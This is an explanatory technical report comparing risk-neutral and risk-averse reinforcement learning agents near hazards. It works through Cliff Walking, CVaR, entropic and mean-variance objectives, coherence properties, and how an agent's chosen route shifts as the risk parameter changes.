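# Risk-averse and risk-neutral reinforcement learning agents near hazards: routes, rewards and near misses

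## Background: why an agent that maximises average reward goes close to a hazard

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Reward is a number that the agent receives after each action, and it is negative when something goes wrong. The standard agent is risk-neutral, which means that it maximises its average total reward and treats two courses of action with the same average as equally good, however different their worst outcomes. A risk-averse agent gives bad totals more weight than their probability alone would, and one number, the risk parameter, usually sets how much more. The difference between the two matters most when the quickest route to a goal runs beside a hazard.

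### A walk beside a cliff

The usual example is *Cliff Walking*, a test problem in the open-source library Gymnasium, which takes place on a grid of four rows and twelve columns. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and the goal is in the bottom right corner. The ten cells between them are a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1. A step into the cliff gives a reward of −100 and puts the agent back at the start.

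Most of the field's vocabulary fits on this grid. Each cell is a state and each of the four moves is an action. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for every action, to each state. One walk from start to goal is an episode, and the total reward of an episode is its return. In many tasks later rewards count for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here G is the return, the Rs are the successive rewards, and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, the penalty for a fall twenty steps ahead counts for only about 36% of its full value, so discounting alone gives a distant hazard less weight. The cliff grid is normally undiscounted (γ = 1). The underlying model is the Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action.

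The route along the cliff's edge takes 13 steps, the route one row higher takes 15, and the route along the top row takes 17. Caution can change an agent's choice of route only when the outcome is uncertain. If every move works as intended, the edge route returns −13 every time, so even the most cautious agent has no reason to avoid it.

Suppose the edge is slippery, so that each time the agent moves right from one of the ten cells above the cliff, it has a one in a thousand chance of falling off instead. About 99 walks in 100 still return −13. Nearly all the others return between −115 and −124, depending on how far the agent got before it fell and had to start again. The average is about −14.1. The next row up takes two more steps and always returns −15, so the risk-neutral agent walks along the edge, even though it falls about once in 100 walks.

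The same agent would move away from the edge if slips were more common. The two routes have equal average returns at a slip chance of roughly 0.19% per cell, and above that the higher row has the better average. In the slippery version of the grid, according to EnvPool's *toy text* documentation, each action moves the agent in the intended direction or one of the two perpendicular directions, with equal probability. A move to the right along the edge then ends in the cliff one time in three, so even a risk-neutral agent would avoid that route. Such an agent compares routes only by their average return and has no preference for danger itself.

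A policy yields a distribution of returns. Wang and Chapman (2021), in *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, say a key limitation of the risk-neutral approach is that it ignores every feature of that distribution except the mean. Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2014), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, describe the risk-averse alternative as accepting a more certain outcome with a possibly lower average.

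*Parametric Return Density Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* (Morimura, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2012) measures the trade-off between average return and risk on a cliff grid with 18 cells. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 12, and falling gave a random penalty that averaged 10. The agent moved in its chosen direction with probability 0.7 and in each of the other three with probability 0.1. The experiment compared Q-learning, a standard risk-neutral algorithm that estimates the average return of each action in each state, with a cautious learner that ranked actions by an estimate of their 10% quantile, the value below which the worst tenth of returns fall. Q-learning earned 12.75 on average and the cautious learner 10.00, but the cautious learner did better at the 1% quantile, with a return of 2.50 against −13.58 for Q-learning.

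At the 10% quantile the learners were almost level (6.20 and 6.58), and at the median Q-learning was well ahead. Caution helped almost only in the rarest outcomes, and it lowered the average reward by about a fifth. The figure of −13.58 varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 9.47, so it is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size.

### Hazards, near misses and clearance

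*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2005) defines the risk of a policy as the probability of entering an "error state", a state that is undesirable or dangerous to enter. This report uses the slightly broader term "hazard" for a state or region where the agent incurs a large penalty, either surely or with some probability. Hazard entry means moving into a hazard. A near miss occurs when the agent comes within a stated distance or time of a hazard without incurring its penalty, so the number of near misses depends on the threshold chosen. Clearance is the agent's smallest distance to a hazard during an episode.

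On the cliff grid, the start and the goal both touch the cliff, so every route has a clearance of one cell when measured over a whole episode. Leaving out the first and last columns gives the three routes clearances of one, two and three cells.

If "near" means within one cell of the cliff, about 99 in 100 walks along the slippery edge are near misses. Each returns −13, exactly what the agent would have earned without the cliff, so the return doesn't show how close the agent came. Anyone who wants to know has to count near misses separately.

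### Where the danger comes from

The slip comes from chance in the environment. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023), a review of 72 papers, calls this domain risk. The same action in the same state can end well or badly, and more learning cannot remove this uncertainty, which is called aleatoric.

An agent's own exploration can also put it in danger. To find out what works, a learning agent must sometimes try actions other than the one that currently seems best. A common method, ε-greedy, is to act at random a fixed fraction ε of the time. In the grid without slips, if ε is 0.1, one action in ten is random and a quarter of the random ones point at the cliff, so each step along the edge has a 2.5% chance of a fall. More than a fifth of attempts at the edge route end in a fall.

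Two well-known algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, learn different routes. Q-learning estimates what each action would be worth if the agent acted greedily from then on, so it learns the edge route and keeps falling off while it explores. Sarsa estimates the average return of the policy the agent is actually following, including its random moves, so it learns the longer, safer path. A detour like this does not in itself prove risk aversion, because both algorithms maximise an average. They differ in whether that average includes the exploratory moves, and if exploration fades gradually, both end up on the edge route.

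An agent may also go near a hazard because it doesn't know where the hazard is or how bad it is. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues give the example of a hole in a deterministic world. An agent that knows about the hole can always avoid it, so the hole poses no domain risk, but a new agent may well fall in. They call this exploration risk, which refers to poorly explored and undesirable transitions rather than to random exploratory moves. This uncertainty is epistemic, and enough experience can remove it.

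A risk parameter can give more weight to the worst part of an agent's estimated return distribution, but it cannot add falls that the estimate lacks. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the distribution of returns describes the intrinsic randomness of the agent's interaction with its environment, not uncertainty about the environment itself. The distribution reflects exploratory moves if the policy under study includes them, but it does not reflect a cliff that the agent has never met.

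### From certain equivalents to learned distributions

Work on risk-averse decisions in Markov decision processes predates most of reinforcement learning. In *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, Howard and Matheson (1972) replaced the average reward with the certain equivalent, which is the guaranteed reward a decision-maker would accept in exchange for the uncertain one. They assumed a constant sensitivity to risk and gave one procedure for processes of finite duration and another for finding the best unchanging policy when the process runs indefinitely.

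Two decades later, Heger (1994) complained in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning* that most researchers in the field had not considered risk, although relying on the expected value "can be treacherous". His algorithm, Q̂-learning, instead looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case total cost, however improbable that worst case is.

Morimura and colleagues later ran Q̂-learning on their cliff grid, and it did badly, with an average return of −0.09 and a median of zero. Even at the 1% quantile, where a worst-case learner should do well, its return was −3.08, compared with 2.50 for the learner that used the 10% quantile. This is probably because a slip on that grid can go in any direction, so almost any attempt to reach the goal could end in a fall, and an agent that considers only the worst case has little reason to try.

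In 2002, Mihatsch and Neuneier looked for an intermediate approach. They thought the worst-case criterion too restrictive and saw no obvious way to turn the older exponential method into an algorithm that learns without a model of the environment. Their algorithm changes the learning step rather than the return. After each action, the agent adds the reward it has just received to its estimate for the new state, then subtracts its earlier estimate. The result is the temporal difference. In Shen and colleagues' description, a parameter κ between −1 and 1 scales these differences. A positive κ gives negative differences more weight and positive ones less, while κ = 0 restores ordinary learning.

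Other methods learn the distribution of returns first and apply an attitude to risk afterwards. Morimura and colleagues did this with distributions of a fixed shape, such as the Gaussian, and found that the choice of shape affected the results. Bellemare and colleagues made the approach prominent in 2017, though they trace the idea back to work from the 1970s. They used it mainly to get better scores on Atari games and still chose actions by their average return. They also found that the estimated distribution converges to the true one when the policy is fixed, but that only the average is guaranteed to converge when the policy is improving at the same time. This matters less for a risk-neutral agent than for a risk-averse one, which depends on the shape of the distribution, especially its lower end.

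*Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives a simple way to get from a return distribution to a risk attitude. The network takes a fraction between 0 and 1 and outputs the corresponding quantile of the return. Averaging these quantiles over evenly drawn fractions gives the mean return, while drawing low fractions more often makes the agent cautious. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the same two steps, in which distributional learning estimates the distribution of returns and a risk measure then reduces it to a single number to maximise.

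Zhang, Sinha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes* that discounted problems without a fixed end remain hard to solve, because the best policy may change over time even though the environment does not.

### Reading a risk parameter

Two parameters that set an agent's caution recur in this literature. The first is α, the level of conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst fraction α of returns. Throughout, α = 1 means risk-neutral and a smaller α means more caution. On the slippery edge above, the worst tenth of returns averages about −24, so an agent with α = 0.1 prefers the next row, where the return is always −15. The second is β, which belongs to the entropic objective, an exponentially weighted average of returns. A β near 0 means risk-neutral and a larger β means more caution.

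Papers often reverse these conventions, sometimes without comment. In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent averages costs over the quantiles from α up to 1, so α = 0 is risk-neutral and α = 0.9 corresponds to α = 0.1 in this report. Shen and colleagues write the entropic parameter as λ, with negative values for risk aversion, so β corresponds to −λ. In the work on implicit quantile networks, β is a function that reshapes the sampling of quantiles. Some control theorists use γ for the risk parameter and β for the discount factor. The safest check is to find the value at which the objective becomes the plain average, then work out whether bad outcomes gain weight above or below it.

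A more cautious setting should move the route away from the hazard and reduce near misses, though it usually lowers average reward. It also changes the learning curve, because the agent then relies on rare bad returns, of which it has few examples.

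## The main risk-averse objectives and what their parameters do

A risk-averse objective reduces a distribution of returns to one score, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest score. Objectives differ in which features of the distribution lower the score, and by how much. Two invented routes illustrate the differences.

The crash route returns 10 with probability 0.7, 6 with probability 0.2, and −20 with probability 0.1, when the agent hits a hazard. Its average return is 6.2. The windfall route mirrors these returns about the same average, returning 2.4 with probability 0.7, 6.4 with probability 0.2, and 32.4 with probability 0.1. Both routes have a variance of 78.76. A risk-neutral agent is indifferent between them and prefers either to a safe route that always returns 5.

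### Mean minus variance

The simplest objective subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average:

score = E[G] − λ Var[G]

E[G] is the average return, Var[G] is the average squared distance from it, and λ sets how cautious the agent is. The agent is risk-neutral at λ = 0. As λ grows, the average matters less, until the agent would choose any certain return, however low, over an uncertain one.

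Variance treats returns above and below the average alike, so unexpectedly high returns lower the score too. With λ = 0.05, the crash route and the windfall route both score 2.26. The windfall route never returns less than 2.4, yet the agent would prefer a guaranteed 2.3.

Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, give a similar example with costs. A robot can run one of two controllers and faces four equally likely disturbances. Across these disturbances, the first controller's costs are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the second's are 2, 2, 3 and 4. Adding the variance to the average cost gives 3.75 for the first controller and about 3.44 for the second, so the robot picks the second, even though its cost is never lower and is higher under one disturbance. The first controller is penalized for its cost of 1 because that cost is far from the average and raises the variance.

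The units of reward also matter. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Variance*, point out that multiplying every reward by c multiplies the average by c but the variance by c², which can change the best policy. With λ = 0.05, the agent prefers the safe route to the crash route, by 5 to 2.26. If all the rewards are divided by ten, it prefers the crash route, by 0.58 to 0.5. Luo, Liu and colleagues also note that the objective is NP-hard to maximise in general, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Ordinary planning builds a good route out of good shorter routes, which can fail when the objective includes variance.

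Some methods avoid the difficulty by using the variance of the individual rewards instead of the variance of the return, but this can penalize a path whose return is certain. In a maze that Luo and colleagues describe, a slightly longer path avoids the one cell with an uncertain reward, so its return is certain. Raising the goal reward from 10 to 20 keeps that return certain but increases the per-step variance from 10 to about 36.4. One algorithm of this kind also subtracts λ times the square of each reward. For a goal reward of 20, even λ = 0.1 subtracts 40, and in their experiments the agent stopped reaching the goal.

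Luo and colleagues replace the variance with the Gini deviation, which is half the average absolute difference between two independent draws of the return. Doubling the rewards doubles the Gini deviation but quadruples the variance.

### The entropic objective

The entropic objective passes each return through an exponential before averaging:

score = −(1/β) ln E[exp(−βG)]

The exponential turns low returns into large numbers, which dominate the average. The logarithm and the division by β convert the result back into units of reward. As β approaches 0, the score approaches the average return, and as β grows without limit, it approaches the worst possible return.

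The entropic score is the certain equivalent that Howard and Matheson used in 1972. An agent with exponential utility values a return G at −exp(−βG) and maximises the average of that value. Taking the logarithm doesn't change how the policies rank, so an agent that maximises the entropic score makes the same choices.

Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria*, expand the objective for small β. With β positive for caution, their result reads:

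score ≈ E[G] − (β/2) Var[G]

For small β, the entropic objective is close to mean minus variance with λ = β/2, and the two are equal when returns are normally distributed. When there is a rare crash, the approximation becomes poor at much smaller β. On the crash route, it gives 5.81 at β = 0.01, where the true score is 5.78, but 2.26 at β = 0.1, where the true score is −1.01. The approximation omits terms that depend on the shape of the distribution, including which side the long tail is on. Because of these terms, the entropic objective scores the two routes differently. At β = 0.05, the crash route scores 3.38 and the windfall route scores 4.82.

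The parameter β is measured in units of one over reward, so a value that works in one task may make the agent far too cautious or too reckless in another. If a crash has probability p and a crash episode earns L less reward than an ordinary one, crashes contribute about as much to the exponential average as all other episodes combined when β is near ln(1/p)/L. For the crash route, where L is about 30, this value is roughly 0.08. For a crash with the same L but a probability of one in a thousand, it is 0.23.

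### Conditional value at risk

As α falls from 1 towards 0, CVaR falls from the average return towards the worst possible return. Rockafellar and Uryasev found a way to write this average of the worst fraction α of returns as a maximisation:

CVaR(α) = max over c of { c − (1/α) E[max(c − G, 0)] }

Here c is a trial threshold, from which the formula subtracts the average shortfall below c divided by α. For the crash route with α = 0.2, a threshold of 0 gives −10, a threshold of 10 gives −9, and a threshold of 6 gives the maximum, −7. This maximum is also the average of the worst fifth of returns, half of which are crashes and half returns of 6. The best threshold is always an α-quantile of the return.

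The formula is useful because, for a fixed c, it is an ordinary average that an agent can estimate from samples. The agent can then adjust c and its policy together.

*On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) studies a family of objectives with this structure, in which a utility function u replaces the shortfall term and the agent maximises c + E[u(G − c)]. An exponential u gives the entropic objective. The paper also lists mean minus half the variance as a member, but the u it uses for this stops rising once G is more than 1 above c, so the objective equals mean minus half the variance only when no return is more than 1 above the average. The advantage of the flat part of u is that a better return can never lower the score.

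CVaR depends only on the worst fraction α of returns. If the crash route's best return rose from 10 to 1,000, its CVaR at α = 0.2 would still be −7. An agent with a small α therefore has no reason to choose the better of two routes that differ only in their ordinary outcomes.

CVaR is easy to confuse with the α-quantile, which finance calls value at risk. The quantile marks where the worst fraction of returns begins but doesn't measure how bad the returns beyond it are. In an example from Majumdar and Pavone, one option costs 1, 2 or 3, and another costs 1, 1.99 or ten billion, both with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Value at risk at the 0.3 level is 2 for the first option and 1.99 for the second, so an agent that minimises it accepts a one in five chance of losing ten billion in order to save 0.01. An agent that minimises CVaR chooses the first option.

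A quantile can also jump when a probability changes slightly. The 10% quantile of the crash route is −20. If the probability of a crash falls from 10% to 9.9%, and the probability of a return of 6 rises to match, the quantile becomes 6, while CVaR at α = 0.1 only moves from −20 to −19.74. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives*, Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and Khodadadian (2026) treat this as a serious problem for an agent that has to estimate the probabilities from data. They average the quantiles over a short interval just below the chosen level. If that interval extends down to zero, the average is CVaR.

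### Reweighted quantiles and the worst of N

CVaR belongs to a larger class, the distortion measures. These are weighted averages of the quantiles of the return:

score = ∫ w(τ) q(τ) dτ, for τ from 0 to 1

Here q(τ) is the τ-quantile and w(τ) is its weight. The weights average 1, and for a risk-averse agent they never increase with τ. Exponential utility changes only the value of each outcome, whereas a distortion measure changes only the probabilities. CVaR sets w(τ) to 1/α for τ up to α and to zero above that.

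A power law lowers the weights gradually. *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* includes one with a parameter η, which is 0 for a risk-neutral agent and negative for a cautious one. The agent draws τ evenly between 0 and 1 and replaces it with 1 − (1 − τ)^(1/(1+|η|)), which is a lower fraction. The resulting weights are:

w(τ) = (1 + |η|)(1 − τ)^|η|

With η = −2, the lowest quantiles get about three times their normal weight, and the median gets three quarters of its normal weight. Only the very top of the distribution has no weight, so an improvement in ordinary outcomes still raises the score. As η becomes more negative, the score approaches the worst return.

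Patel and Ruszczyński (2026), in *Mini-Batch Risk-Averse Deep Q-Learning*, describe an agent that draws N possible next states for the same state and action and keeps the value of the worst one. Averaging this value over many repetitions gives the expected value of the worst of N states. With N = 1 this is the plain average, and as N grows it approaches the worst case. They prove that this expected value is a distortion measure. Written for rewards, its weights match those of the power law with 1 + |η| = N, so N = 3 corresponds to η = −2.

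They also show that the expected worst of N is a mixture of CVaRs at different levels. The average level in the mixture is α = 2/(N + 1), or 0.67 for N = 2 and 0.18 for N = 10, which gives a rough way to compare the two parameters.

For N = 2, the score is the average minus the Gini deviation, which is the objective of Luo and colleagues with their multiplier λ set to 1. The Gini deviation is the same for a distribution and its mirror image, so the crash route and the windfall route both score 3.02. But the expected worst of two draws cannot be lower than the worst possible return, so the absurd swap for a guaranteed 2.3 cannot happen. If λ is above 1, this protection is lost because the best returns get negative weight, and the objective has the same fault as the variance objective.

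The table gives scores for both routes, along with the setting at which an agent begins to prefer the safe route to the crash route.

| Objective | Setting | Crash route | Windfall route | Safe route preferred to crash route when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean minus variance | λ = 0.05 | 2.26 | 2.26 | λ > 0.015 |
| Entropic | β = 0.05 | 3.38 | 4.82 | β > 0.025 |
| CVaR | α = 0.2 | −7.00 | 2.40 | α < 0.76 |
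| Power-law distortion | η = −2 | 0.33 | 2.53 | η < −0.36 |
| Expected worst of N | N = 3 | 0.33 | 2.53 | N ≥ 2 |

Rescaling the rewards and the safe route's return by the same factor would change the thresholds for λ and β but not those for α, η and N.

### Coherence

Finance researchers listed the properties that a sensible risk measure should have, and they call a measure with all of them coherent. Majumdar and Pavone apply the idea to robots. They imagine an agency that makes a robot's owner deposit enough money to cover the robot's possible costs, and ask how a reasonable agency would set the deposit.

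- **Monotonicity:** a robot that costs at least as much as another in every circumstance needs at least as large a deposit.
- **Translation:** a fixed extra cost raises the deposit by exactly that amount.
- **Scaling:** if every cost doubles, so does the deposit.
- **Subadditivity:** two robots together need no more than the sum of their separate deposits, because one may do well when the other does badly.

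For a score based on rewards the directions reverse, so that the combined score must be at least the sum of the separate scores.

CVaR, the power-law distortion and the expected worst of N have all four properties. So does any other distortion measure whose weights never increase from bad returns to good ones. Majumdar and Pavone also require that the deposit depend only on the distribution of costs, and that it include no discount for combining costs that always rise and fall together. The measures that meet all six requirements are exactly the mixtures of CVaRs at different levels.

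Mean minus variance has only the translation property. Majumdar and Pavone say it lacks that property too, but this appears to be a slip, because adding a fixed amount to every outcome shifts the mean by that amount and leaves the variance unchanged.

The entropic objective satisfies monotonicity and translation but not scaling or subadditivity. At β = 0.05, the crash route scores 3.38. If every return on it doubles, scaling requires a score of 6.76, but the entropic score is −2.02. The same numbers violate subadditivity, because doubling the returns is the same as adding two copies of the route that always crash at the same time.

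Value at risk fails only subadditivity. Suppose two robots each have an independent 4% chance of crashing. At the 5% level, neither robot's value at risk includes a crash, but the pair's does, because the chance that at least one of them crashes is 7.84%.

Some of these failures are more serious than others. An agent whose objective lacks monotonicity can choose a route that is worse than another in every circumstance, which is hard to defend. Failing the scaling test is less damaging, because it may be reasonable to fear a loss of 200 more than twice as much as a loss of 100. In practice, failing it means that β needs a new value whenever the rewards change scale. Subadditivity matters for a fleet operator but less for a single robot on a single path. Majumdar and Pavone themselves doubt that it has a clear meaning for low-level control, where the robot cannot carry out the parts of a task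 separately.

Every coherent score also equals the lowest average return over some set of alternative probabilities, which matters when an agent has misjudged a hazard.

A coherent measure can still be useless in practice. The worst case is coherent, but Mortensen and Talebi prove that no fixed number of samples is enough to guarantee that an algorithm learns it to a given accuracy. For example, an action might always lead to a good state in one world, but lead to a bad state once in a million tries in another. The worst cases are far apart, but a few thousand samples from each world will almost certainly look identical. However many samples the agent takes, a bad outcome can be rare enough for it to miss. CVaR with a fixed α above zero avoids this problem, because an outcome that rare has little effect on the score.

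### From learned quantiles to an action

To use a distortion measure, an agent needs the quantiles of the return for each action. Implicit quantile networks learn them by quantile regression, which weights errors differently depending on whether the estimate is too high or too low. For the 10% quantile, a sampled return below the current estimate lowers it with a weight of 0.9, and a sampled return above it raises it with a weight of 0.1. The estimate settles where about a tenth of the returns lie below it. The sampled return is partly an estimate, since it is the reward just received plus a discounted quantile from the next state.

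An agent using CVaR with α = 0.1 averages each action's quantiles at fractions drawn between 0 and 0.1, then takes the action with the highest average. The experiments in *Implicit Quantile Networks* used 32 draws per decision. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains that for other distortion measures, the agent draws fractions in proportion to their weights.

Risk aversion affects only the choice of action. The network still learns the whole return distribution, using quantile fractions drawn uniformly, but it learns the distribution for a cautious policy because the training target also uses a cautious action in the next state. The agent recalculates CVaR in each state over the return still to come, which is not the same as maximising the CVaR of the whole episode.

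*Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* compares several attitudes to risk on six Atari games, scored by average points. Two risk-averse settings clearly beat the risk-neutral agent on *Asterix* and *Assault*. The more cautious of them, CVaR with α = 0.1, did somewhat worse than the risk-neutral agent on *Q\*bert* and *Space Invaders*. Caution may have helped because it keeps the agent alive for longer, which brings more points in many games, but the experiment did not test that explanation. These results show that a risk-averse agent need not earn less on average. In theory the risk-neutral optimum has the highest average, but a trained agent may fall well short of it.

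The expected worst of N samples can be estimated without quantiles. Patel and Ruszczyński sample N next states and use a weighted mixture of their average value and their worst value as the training target. Because the objective is an average over batches of N, a single batch gives an unbiased estimate as long as the next-state values are correct. While those values are still noisy, the worst of several estimates tends to be worse than the true worst value. The method also needs N outcomes of the same action in the same state, which a simulator can supply, whereas a robot in the field gets only one.

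### Weighting bad surprises more heavily

The cheapest approach, Mihatsch and Neuneier's uneven weighting of temporal differences, needs neither a learned distribution nor extra samples. With V for the agent's estimate, δ for the temporal difference and a for the size of the learning step, their rule is:

V ← V + a w δ, where w = 1 − κ if δ ≥ 0, and w = 1 + κ if δ < 0

With κ = 0.5, a bad surprise (a negative δ) moves the estimate three times as far as a good surprise of the same size. With returns from the crash route, the estimate then settles around 1.83 instead of 6.2. The agent begins to prefer the safe route when κ passes about 0.19. At κ = 1, good surprises have no effect, so the estimate falls towards the worst return. The rule resembles quantile regression, but it uses the size of each surprise as well as its direction.

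The rule makes an agent cautious, but its estimates do not match the entropic objective. Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, explain why an exact match is difficult. The entropic score is the logarithm of an average, and a single sample gives an unbiased estimate of the average but not of its logarithm. Their own rule replaces the fixed weights with a smooth curve. With β positive for caution, it is:

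w = 2 / (1 + exp(βδ))

A large negative surprise gets a weight close to 2, a large positive one gets a weight close to 0, and at β = 0 every surprise has a weight of 1. If the target is Gaussian, the expected update is provably zero exactly at the entropic score. In a test with 4,000 samples per run, the estimates settled around the correct values for Gaussian data. For data spread evenly between −2 and 2, they settled at the wrong values, though still in the right order as β changed.

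Returns near a hazard are seldom Gaussian, because a rare crash gives them a long lower tail. On the crash route with β = 0.05, the rule settles at about 4.30, while the true entropic score is 3.38. An agent using the rule on this route would be less cautious than its β implies.

Delétang and colleagues also measured how much reward agents would give up for certainty. The agents chose repeatedly between a fixed payoff and one drawn from a Gaussian distribution. As β rose, they accepted a lower fixed payoff instead of the gamble. Even the agent with β = 0 was slightly risk-averse, probably because of random exploration during training. In some cases the more cautious agents chose almost at random, which Delétang and colleagues could not fully explain.

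The smooth weights can also slow learning. If a cautious agent starts with an estimate that is much too low, nearly every surprise is large and positive, so nearly every weight is close to zero and the estimate hardly moves. Delétang and colleagues suggest setting a minimum weight, at least for the first few updates.

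## How the route changes as the risk parameter changes

As the risk parameter changes, every route's score changes smoothly. The agent switches routes only when another route's score overtakes its current route's, so changing the parameter between these switching points does not affect its behaviour.

### Three routes past a hazard

Suppose an agent has three ways to reach a goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, and hitting the hazard gives a further −50, after which the walk continues as before. The edge route takes 10 steps and hits the hazard in 5% of walks. The middle route takes 13 steps and hits it in 1% of walks. The detour takes 16 steps and never hits it. No walk hits the hazard twice, and rewards are not discounted.

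The edge route returns −10 on most walks and −60 when the agent hits the hazard, for an average of −12.5. The middle route returns −13 or −63 and averages −13.5. The detour always returns −16. A risk-neutral agent therefore takes the edge route.

An agent that maximises CVaR looks at the worst fraction α of walks. If α is at least 0.05, that fraction contains every edge walk that hits the hazard. Averaged over all walks, the hazard costs 0.05 × 50 = 2.5, so averaged over the worst fraction it costs 2.5/α. The scores are:

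edge route: −10 − 2.5/α, for α of at least 0.05

middle route: −13 − 0.5/α, for α of at least 0.01

detour: −16

The edge and middle routes both score −13.75 at α = 2/3. The middle route and the detour have equal scores at α = 1/6. Below α = 0.05, the edge route scores −60, far worse than the detour.

The switching points for the entropic objective have no such simple formula, but solving for them numerically gives β ≈ 0.017 and β ≈ 0.061. For mean minus variance, the variances are 118.75 on the edge route, 24.75 on the middle route and zero on the detour, so the agent switches at λ ≈ 0.011 and λ ≈ 0.101.

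| | Edge route | Middle route | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | α above 0.67 | α from 0.17 to 0.67 | α below 0.17 |
| Entropic | β below 0.017 | β from 0.017 to 0.061 | β above 0.061 |
| Mean minus variance | λ below 0.011 | λ from 0.011 to 0.101 | λ above 0.101 |
| Expected worst of N | N = 1 | N from 2 to 6 | N of 7 or more |
| Average return | −12.5 | −13.5 | −16 |
| Hazard entries per 1,000 walks | 50 | 10 | 0 |

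All four objectives produce the same sequence of routes, but converting between their parameters is not always accurate. The small-β approximation λ = β/2 converts the variance agent's switching points to β ≈ 0.021 and β ≈ 0.20. The first is close to the true value of 0.017, but the second is more than three times the true value.

For CVaR, the switching point between two of these routes is:

α = (difference in hazard probability × cost of the hazard) / difference in steps

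For the edge and middle routes this gives 0.04 × 50 / 3 = 2/3. If the hazard penalty were 100 instead of 50, the result would be 4/3, which is above 1, so even a risk-neutral agent would take the middle route. The switch to the detour would move from α = 1/6 to α = 1/3. An agent with α = 0.25 takes the middle route in the original task and the detour in the modified one, so we can infer little about the route from α without knowing the task.

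### Flat stretches and jumps

In this example, the agent takes the same route, earns the same average reward and enters the hazard just as often when α is lowered from 1 to 0.7. Lowering α from 0.7 to 0.6 cuts hazard entries by four fifths and lowers its average reward by 1. The route then stays the same until α falls below 1/6, when the remaining hazard entries disappear and the average reward drops by another 2.5.

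The number of near misses also changes abruptly. If only the edge route runs close enough to the hazard to count as near, 950 in 1,000 edge walks are near misses, and almost all of them disappear at α = 2/3.

An experimenter who tested only α = 1, 0.9 and 0.7 would conclude that the parameter has no effect, while one who tested only 0.7 and 0.6 would conclude that the agent is extremely sensitive to it. Testing a few widely spaced settings can also make a jump look like a gradual trend, because a line through the points hides where the change happened.

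The second jump gives up ten times as much reward per avoided hazard entry as the first. Over 1,000 walks, moving from the edge to the middle route lowers total reward by 1,000 units and avoids 40 hazard entries, or 25 units per entry avoided. Moving from the middle route to the detour lowers total reward by another 2,500 units and avoids 10 more entries, or 250 units each. These losses already account for the 50 units that each avoided entry saves.

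Some routes are not worth taking at any α. Suppose the middle route took 14 steps and hit the hazard in 3% of walks. It would still be safer than the edge route and have a better average than the detour, but its score would be −14 − 1.5/α. At α ≈ 0.42, the edge route and the detour both score −16, while the middle route would score −17.6. As α fell, the agent would therefore switch directly from the edge route to the detour.

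In other tasks, one route is best at every setting. *Beyond Expectations* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) discusses second-order stochastic dominance, which amounts to comparing two distributions by their CVaR at every level. If one route scores at least as well as another at every α, no choice of α can favour the other. The parameter matters here because none of the three original routes dominates another. But if the middle route were closed and the edge route hit the hazard in 13% of walks, the edge route's average would be −16.5. CVaR never exceeds the average, so the detour, which always scores −16, would be better at every α, and even a risk-neutral agent would take it.

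Cen and colleagues also warn that an agent that trades the mean against a measure of risk can choose an option that another option dominates. The variance agent does this when it gives up the windfall route for a guaranteed 2.3.

### Would a larger penalty do the same?

A designer could leave the agent risk-neutral and raise the penalty for hitting the hazard. With a penalty of L, the average return is −10 − 0.05L on the edge route, −13 − 0.01L on the middle route and −16 on the detour. The agent switches to the middle route when L exceeds 75 and to the detour when L exceeds 300.

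These are the same routes in the same order, and for CVaR the match is exact. The edge route's CVaR score is −10 − 0.05 × (50/α), which is its average return with a hazard penalty of 50/α (75 at α = 2/3 and 300 at α = 1/6). As long as α is at least 0.05, a risk-neutral agent with that penalty ranks the three routes as the CVaR agent does, so a larger penalty can replace the risk measure.

The match depends on three features of the example: each route has only one possible return when nothing goes wrong, a walk hits the hazard at most once, and the worst fraction α is large enough to include every walk that hits it. If any of these is missing, the penalty and the risk measure can lead to different routes.

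Adding a corridor far from the hazard shows why a single ordinary return is needed. The corridor usually takes 8 steps, but in one walk in five a queue increases this to 30. Its average return is −12.4, slightly better than the edge route's, so a risk-neutral agent takes the corridor, and raising the hazard penalty strengthens that preference. The corridor's CVaR is −8 − 4.4/α for α of at least 0.2, so a CVaR agent stops choosing it once α falls below 0.95.

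At first, between α = 0.95 and α = 2/3, greater risk aversion moves that agent from a corridor with no hazard to the edge route, where it hits the hazard in 5% of walks. The agent is avoiding bad returns, and a long queue lowers the return just as a crash does. A penalty on a particular hazard may therefore work better than a risk measure at keeping the agent away from it.

Risk-neutral and CVaR agents can also choose differently when plans differ in how often two hazards are hit in the same walk. Suppose two plans take equally long and pass the same two hazards, each with a penalty of 50. Under the first plan, a tenth of walks hit both hazards and the rest hit neither. Under the second, a tenth of walks hit only the left hazard, another tenth hit only the right one, and the rest hit neither. The average loss depends on how often each hazard is hit, but not on whether both are hit in the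 same walk. Each hazard is hit equally often under both plans, so a risk-neutral agent is indifferent between them whatever the two penalties are. For a CVaR agent with α = 0.1, the average loss in the worst tenth of walks is 100 under the first plan and 50 under the second. CVaR agents strictly prefer the second plan at any α below 0.2.

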